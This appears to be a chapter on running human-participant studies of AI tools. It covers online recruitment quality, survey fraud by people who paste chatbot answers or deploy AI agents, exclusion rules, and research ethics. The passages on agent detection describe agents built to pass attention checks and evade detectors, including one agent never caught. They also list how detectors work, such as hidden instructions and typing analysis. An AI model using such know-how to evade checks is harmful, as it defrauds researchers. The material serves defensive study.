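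Like selective dropout, removing the rule-breakers can bias the result. If the people who find the task hardest are the most tempted to cheat, removing them would make the AI look less useful than it is. It is safer to keep everyone in their assigned group and divide the difference in scores by the difference in AI use, 7/(1 − 0.3) = 10. This estimates the effect for people who used AI only because of their assignment. The calculation requires honest answers about who used AI, which is a better reason to offer an amnesty. In the advertising experiment, the logs could also help, because text pasted from another chatbot appears all at once.

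The model can also change without warning. One expert noticed that the same model had begun refusing more requests while the team was still designing its study. If some participants use the old version and others the new one, the result averages two treatments. Paskov and colleagues point out that the comparison with the control group can still be valid if a change affects everyone equally, but it then measures the effect of a changing system. Recruiting for both groups throughout the study and recording the version used in each session would let researchers check whether the results jumped when the model changed.

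A fixed version solves this problem but goes out of date. Ju and Aral ran their agent on GPT-4o, and by the latest version of the paper they were using a GPT-5.4 model to label messages. Unlike rerunning a benchmark, repeating the experiment with a newer agent would require new participants. The new participants would also have more experience with AI, so a second trial could find a larger effect even with the same agent.

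One expert expected complete beginners to gain little from AI until they had spent months learning to use it. Researchers can measure skill beforehand and randomise beginners and experienced users separately, so that the groups being compared contain the same mix. Participants in the Pairit study reported their experience with chatbots only after the task, when a good or bad session could already have influenced their answers. Training everyone first reduces differences in skill, but the study then measures how much AI helps people once they have learned to use it, rather than how much it helps them now. The effect after training may matter more when deciding whether to release a model that people will use for years.

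Paskov and colleagues collected these remedies from experts but didn't test them. The advertising experiment shows that using a fixed version and raters who see only the ads is practical, but it doesn't show how much either improves the results. Some of the other remedies would be easy to test within an ordinary trial. Researchers could offer an amnesty to a random half of the control group and see whether more people admit to using AI, or train a random half of the AI group and measure how much the effect grows.

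## Recruiting online: data quality, consent, pay and reporting

The participants in the advertising experiment came from Prolific, and those in the first Overcooked tests came from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Researchers who recruit through such websites rarely see their participants, so they have to judge from the data whether people were paying attention, and now also whether a person produced the answers.

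### Where to find attentive people

Some bad data is normal, even in a laboratory. In *From Lab-Testing to Web-Testing in Cognitive Research*, students at the University of Geneva did a memory task in a closely monitored laboratory, and only 87.6% of the records passed all the quality criteria. An online sample in which a tenth of people fail similar checks isn't necessarily worse than a lab sample.

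*Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) compared participants from MTurk, Prolific, CloudResearch, Qualtrics and a student pool. People from Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely than the others to pass attention checks, follow instructions and remember what they had read. A high-quality respondent on Prolific cost $1.90.

*Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* explains that MTurk screened workers mainly by how often researchers had rejected their earlier tasks. This screening was weak because academics usually pay everyone who finishes, so an account that produced bad data could keep a good record. Early MTurk samples were diverse but leaned liberal and had very few older people. Student pools usually cover an even narrower range of ages.

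The most useful recent comparison is by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. To detect AI agents, here meaning programs that operate a browser and complete a survey on their own, they gave a survey with 12 tests to respondents on seven platforms and to 211 people in person. The table shows how many respondents failed the best single test, which looked at typing, and how many failed at least one of the five best tests.

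| Source | People | Failed typing test | Failed any of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

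The in-person group shows how often real people fail. Without it, the researchers might have kept tests that tripped up more than 16% of humans. If the five tests catch every agent and wrongly flag a share α of people, a failure rate of f implies that the share of agents is

(f − α)/(1 − α).

With α = 2.4%, this gives 3.7% for Prolific and 39.5% for MTurk. The true shares may well be lower, because people at home can also fail by looking up answers or pasting text, which they are less likely to do in front of a research assistant. Prolific's failure rate isn't reliably higher than the in-person rate (p ≈ .07).

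Unusable responses also raise the price of each usable one. If only 59% of MTurk responses were usable and 94% of Prolific's were, an MTurk response had to be at least 37% cheaper to match Prolific's price per usable response.

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 preprint with 5,200 respondents, reports AI agents in 11 to 16% of MTurk responses and at most 1% of responses from other providers. Differences in quality between human participants mattered several times more. Companies that run their own panels supplied better data than marketplaces and cost the least per usable response, despite higher prices. Prolific, which runs such a panel, funded the study, but the finding is more believable because Douglas and colleagues also rated Prolific highly.

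Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to *Amazon's notice Mechanical Turk is no longer available (2026)*. Its record still matters for judging older studies, although the workers who played Overcooked in 2019 did not have chatbots to help them.

### Answers written with a language model

A person pasting in a chatbot's answer is a different problem from an agent completing the whole survey. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes an agent that completes one survey from an agent that keeps a believable account on a platform for months. Evidence that an agent can complete a survey doesn't show that agents are maintaining such accounts.

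In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy and recorded what people typed, copied and pasted. They suspected anyone who copied questions out and pasted long text in, pasted at least once per open question, or admitted using a language model. That was 8% of the 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on MTurk.

With so few people, the true figure for Prolific could be from about 3% to 19%. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related internet addresses, so the 49 accounts may not have belonged to 49 independent people. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of people tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. That figure is better read as an upper limit on LLM use, since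 people also copy text for other reasons.

In the drone survey, the answers suspected of coming from a language model were longer than the others, with a median of 31 words against 12, and more alike. Such answers are a particular problem for developers who want human text to train a user simulator, because the simulator would partly imitate another language model.

The suspected participants took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the rest, though the difference wasn't significant. Removing the fastest respondents, a common precaution, would have missed many of them. They did worse than the rest on a multiple-choice comprehension question that current chatbots answer correctly. Xu and Malkin guess that they used a chatbot for the open questions and clicked carelessly through the other questions.

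When the researchers asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they suspected nobody of using it. The drop from four people to none could easily be chance (p ≈ .12), but the request is easy to add. Blocking copy and paste was less successful: on MTurk, it seemed to reduce the use of language models, but 29.4% of participants gave poor answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

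### Agents that complete the whole survey

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that answered as an invented person and remembered its earlier answers. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, so passing these checks is no longer good evidence that a respondent is human.

Westwood's experiment doesn't show how many agents are taking surveys. Rothschild and colleagues also object that he withheld his code, so others can't verify the result. PNAS, which had published his article, rejected their reply, and two of them have worked for or advised Prolific. But they are right to distinguish what an agent can do from what agents are doing, and the audits support that distinction.

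Newer defences look for what agents do differently from people, rather than what agents can't do. They include analysing typing rhythm, asking for knowledge that few people have, and hiding instructions that only a program would read. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, commercial agents with simple instructions failed at least one of the five best checks every time. So did six agents designed to avoid detection, whose expert designers hadn't seen the survey. When a person helped the agent, detection fell to 67% for one of the three commercial products.

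A seventh expert, who knew the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that the researchers never caught. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run for a payment of $1. Using it would therefore lose money, but cheaper models would weaken this protection. It makes sense for researchers to vary their checks and wait until recruitment is over to publish them.

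Platforms have their own detectors. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Zero errors in 124 is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3/124, or 2.4%. The 125 AI surveys came from only five agents, 25 from each, so the detector might do worse with others. Westwood points out that outsiders can't check the claim, because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

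When few respondents are AI agents, even a small false-alarm rate can mean that most of those flagged are human. Suppose 10 of 1,000 respondents are agents and the tests catch them all. A false-alarm rate of 2.4% also flags about 24 of the 990 people, so about seven in ten of the 34 flagged respondents are human. A researcher can reasonably leave all 34 out of the analysis, but refusing to pay them would mostly punish honest people.

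### Why a live game may be harder to fake

Overcooked players in the 2021 tests could act five times a second. An agent that has to look at the screen, consult a language model and then press a key would probably be idle for much of the game. The server also records every move and its timing, so researchers have far more behaviour to examine than they would with a paragraph of text.

This protection depends on speed, so it is weaker in turn-based games like Hanabi and even weaker for a single offer in an ultimatum game. Someone could also write a program to play a well-known game, since good Overcooked agents already exist. The audits described here tested surveys, so the protection in live games is inferred from how slow the agents were. Participants may also play honestly and then have a chatbot fill in the questionnaire, which would make their answers useless even though their game scores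 were valid.

Unusable participants affect a larger share of the data in group studies. If 6% of participants are unusable, about 12% of pairs and 22% of groups of four contain at least one. Rilla and colleagues warn that people who suspect a machine is playing may cooperate less even when everyone is human, so prominent warnings about bots may change the behaviour under study. A supervised video session is the safest option, but it takes a lot of staff time and raises privacy concerns.

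### Fix the exclusion rules first

Excluding respondents can change a study's result. Zhang and colleagues asked their respondents how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed the tests, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and the difference was no longer significant (p = .14). Removing these respondents was reasonable, but a researcher who preferred the first result could have found reasons to keep them.

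Suppose two AI partners are equally good, and a researcher compares them under five sensible exclusion rules. If all five rules remove the same people, the chance that at least one gives p < .05 is 5%. If the five results were independent, it would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Real rules remove some of the same people, so the chance is somewhere in between.

Xu and Malkin wrote their rules after inspecting the responses, which is fine in a study about how to detect AI use. A study that borrows these rules to compare partners should choose the thresholds in advance. For example, the public registration of *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets* (Kuruvila, Naidu and Song, 2026) names three ways of measuring AI use, one of them a yes-or-no measure specified beforehand, and refers to a written analysis plan.

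A usable exclusion rule states which checks count, how many failures lead to exclusion, what happens to unfinished games and whether the researchers will recruit replacements. The checks should come before random assignment where possible, so that a frustrating partner can't cause the failures. This may have happened in the Overcooked games that Carroll and colleagues removed. Researchers can't check in advance whether someone will stand idle during a game, so it is best to report results both with and without the games in which someone did.

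### What AI papers report about participants

Besides good data, researchers owe their readers an account of how they treated participants. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) examined how often AI papers report treating participants properly. McKee used a language model to read 9,556 papers from two large conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, and found that 838 of them, or about 9%, involved collecting new data from people.

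| Practice reported | NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | AAAI, 2021–2023 | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethical review | 53.6% | 9.9% | 25.8% |
| Consent | 43.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Pay | 33.6% | 19.5% | 24.6% |

The last column holds weighted averages, and all three imply that about 36% of the 838 papers came from NeurIPS. Roughly 300 papers were therefore from NeurIPS, or 6% of its total, and 535 from AAAI, or 12% of its total. AAAI papers collected human data about twice as often as NeurIPS papers but reported less about it.

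These figures describe only what papers report, and a team may have obtained consent without mentioning it. The language model may also have missed a sentence, because it processed each paper in pieces of 1,000 characters. McKee spot-checked its explanations and removed a few papers that hadn't involved people, but he gives no error rate for the other judgements. He calls the audit exploratory and recommends adding expert review.

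### Are annotators participants?

The audit also counted papers that used only annotators, the people who label data for training. Researchers disagree about whether annotators are research participants. McKee notes that the Association for Computational Linguistics' checklist distinguishes them from human subjects. Others argue that unrecognised work on a dataset is a form of participation and creates similar duties. Some papers in the audit may have left out any mention of ethical review because their authors thought the question didn't apply.

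The disagreement is over whether the data must be about the person who provides them. US regulations define a human subject as someone "about whom" a researcher obtains information. A worker who marks the cats in a photograph mostly provides information about the photograph. McKee's definition is broader, covering anyone who provides or contributes information to researchers, and would include this worker. His reason is that participants get oversight and protection that may be missing for annotators, for instance those who have to read disturbing material.

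People recruited for cooperative AI studies usually count as participants even under the narrower definition, because they provide information about their own behaviour and tastes when they play Overcooked or say which partner they prefer. They still count as participants if a developer later uses the same records to train an agent.

### Four principles and what follows from them

McKee takes three of his four principles from the Belmont Report, which a US commission wrote after officials had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades in a study at Tuskegee. Autonomy means that people choose freely whether to take part. Beneficence means avoiding harm and ensuring that the benefits outweigh the risks. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. McKee adds accountability, the duty to explain and answer for the research, largely because companies have so much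 influence over AI.

His guidelines start with review by people who have no stake in the study. Participants should then be told in plain language what they will do, the risks, the pay, whom to contact and how to withdraw. They should also be told that the research involves AI and what the research is for. The ultimatum-game experiments showed that this information can change how people play, which is a reason to measure the effect rather than hide the purpose.

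If a participant withdraws after a behaviour clone has trained on their games, deleting the games from the dataset doesn't remove what the clone learned from them. McKee asks for consent forms to state when it becomes too late to withdraw data. For a clone, a sensible deadline is the day before training starts.

He recommends paying an hourly rate based on a living wage. He cites a study in which the median worker on a popular platform earned $2 an hour, and notes that workers also spend unpaid time searching for tasks and reading instructions. Researchers should pay extra if a session runs over and pay people who leave early for the time they spent. Very high pay can also be a problem if it tempts people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse.

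Detecting fraud can require data that intrudes on participants' privacy. Xu and Malkin told participants that they would record internet addresses, typing and mouse movements. In one case, the log showed that a participant had pasted text containing the words "Ask ChatGPT" and deleted them before submitting. This was excellent evidence, but such logs also keep text that people decided not to send. Researchers could store a few summary measures of typing and delete the raw record after applying the exclusion rule. Storing too little can also cause problems. Koster and colleagues kept no identifying information, so they couldn't be certain that their investors were all new.

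The published paper should name the body that reviewed the study and give the outcome, and report how the researchers obtained consent, where and how they recruited, how long sessions took, what participants were asked to do and what they earned on average. Many journals in psychology and human-computer interaction require key ethical disclosures for publication. The AI guidance McKee found in 2023 covered several of these details but not all. Conferences revise their requirements, and review has to come before data collection, so a team should read the current requirements before recruiting anyone.

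### When a company runs the study

A company may want data that help its product even if the task isn't in participants' interests. It also has far more money and legal knowledge than they do. McKee gives the example of a confidentiality agreement for testing a new model. Even if the agreement lets participants report harm, its language may frighten them into keeping quiet. Employees asked to join their company's study may find it hard to refuse.

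US research rules cover only federally funded studies, though nearly all American universities apply them to all their research. McKee disputes the argument companies sometimes make that their tests aren't research because they improve a product instead of producing general knowledge. Some companies have set up their own review bodies, including Microsoft Research in 2013 and Google DeepMind, where McKee works, in 2019. An internal committee is much better than none and may understand the technology well. But McKee also says reviewers shouldn't stand to gain financially from the outcome, a condition that employees who own shares in the company may not meet.

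### A budget for 120 people

Suppose a developer needs usable data from 120 people who each spend 30 minutes playing with AI partners. Each person earns $7.50 in base pay, at the $15 an hour Xu and Malkin used, plus an average bonus of $3 tied to the team's score. Suppose also that the platform's fee is one third of all payments; real fees vary and need checking. The developer runs a pilot with 12 people and expects to exclude 10% of the main sample. This is higher than the 6% who failed the tests on Prolific because some people may not finish their games.

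To get usable data from 120 people, the developer has to recruit 120/0.9, or about 134. The developer pays everyone, including those whose data are excluded.

| Item | People | Pay and bonuses | With platform fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot | 12 | $126 | $168 |
| Usable participants | 120 | $1,260 | $1,680 |
| Expected exclusions | 14 | $147 | $196 |
| Total | 146 | $1,533 | $2,044 |

Recruiting 134 people gives usable data from 120 on average, but the study would have a nearly 40% chance of falling short of 120. Recruiting 140 reduces that risk to about 4% and costs another $84. If sessions turn out to take 36 minutes, each participant is owed another $1.50, which adds $292 to the original total.

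The budget also assumes that each person plays only with AI. If people played in pairs and excluding one person made the pair's data unusable, only 81% of pairs would remain. The developer would then need 75 pairs, or 150 people instead of 134, which would cost $224 more.
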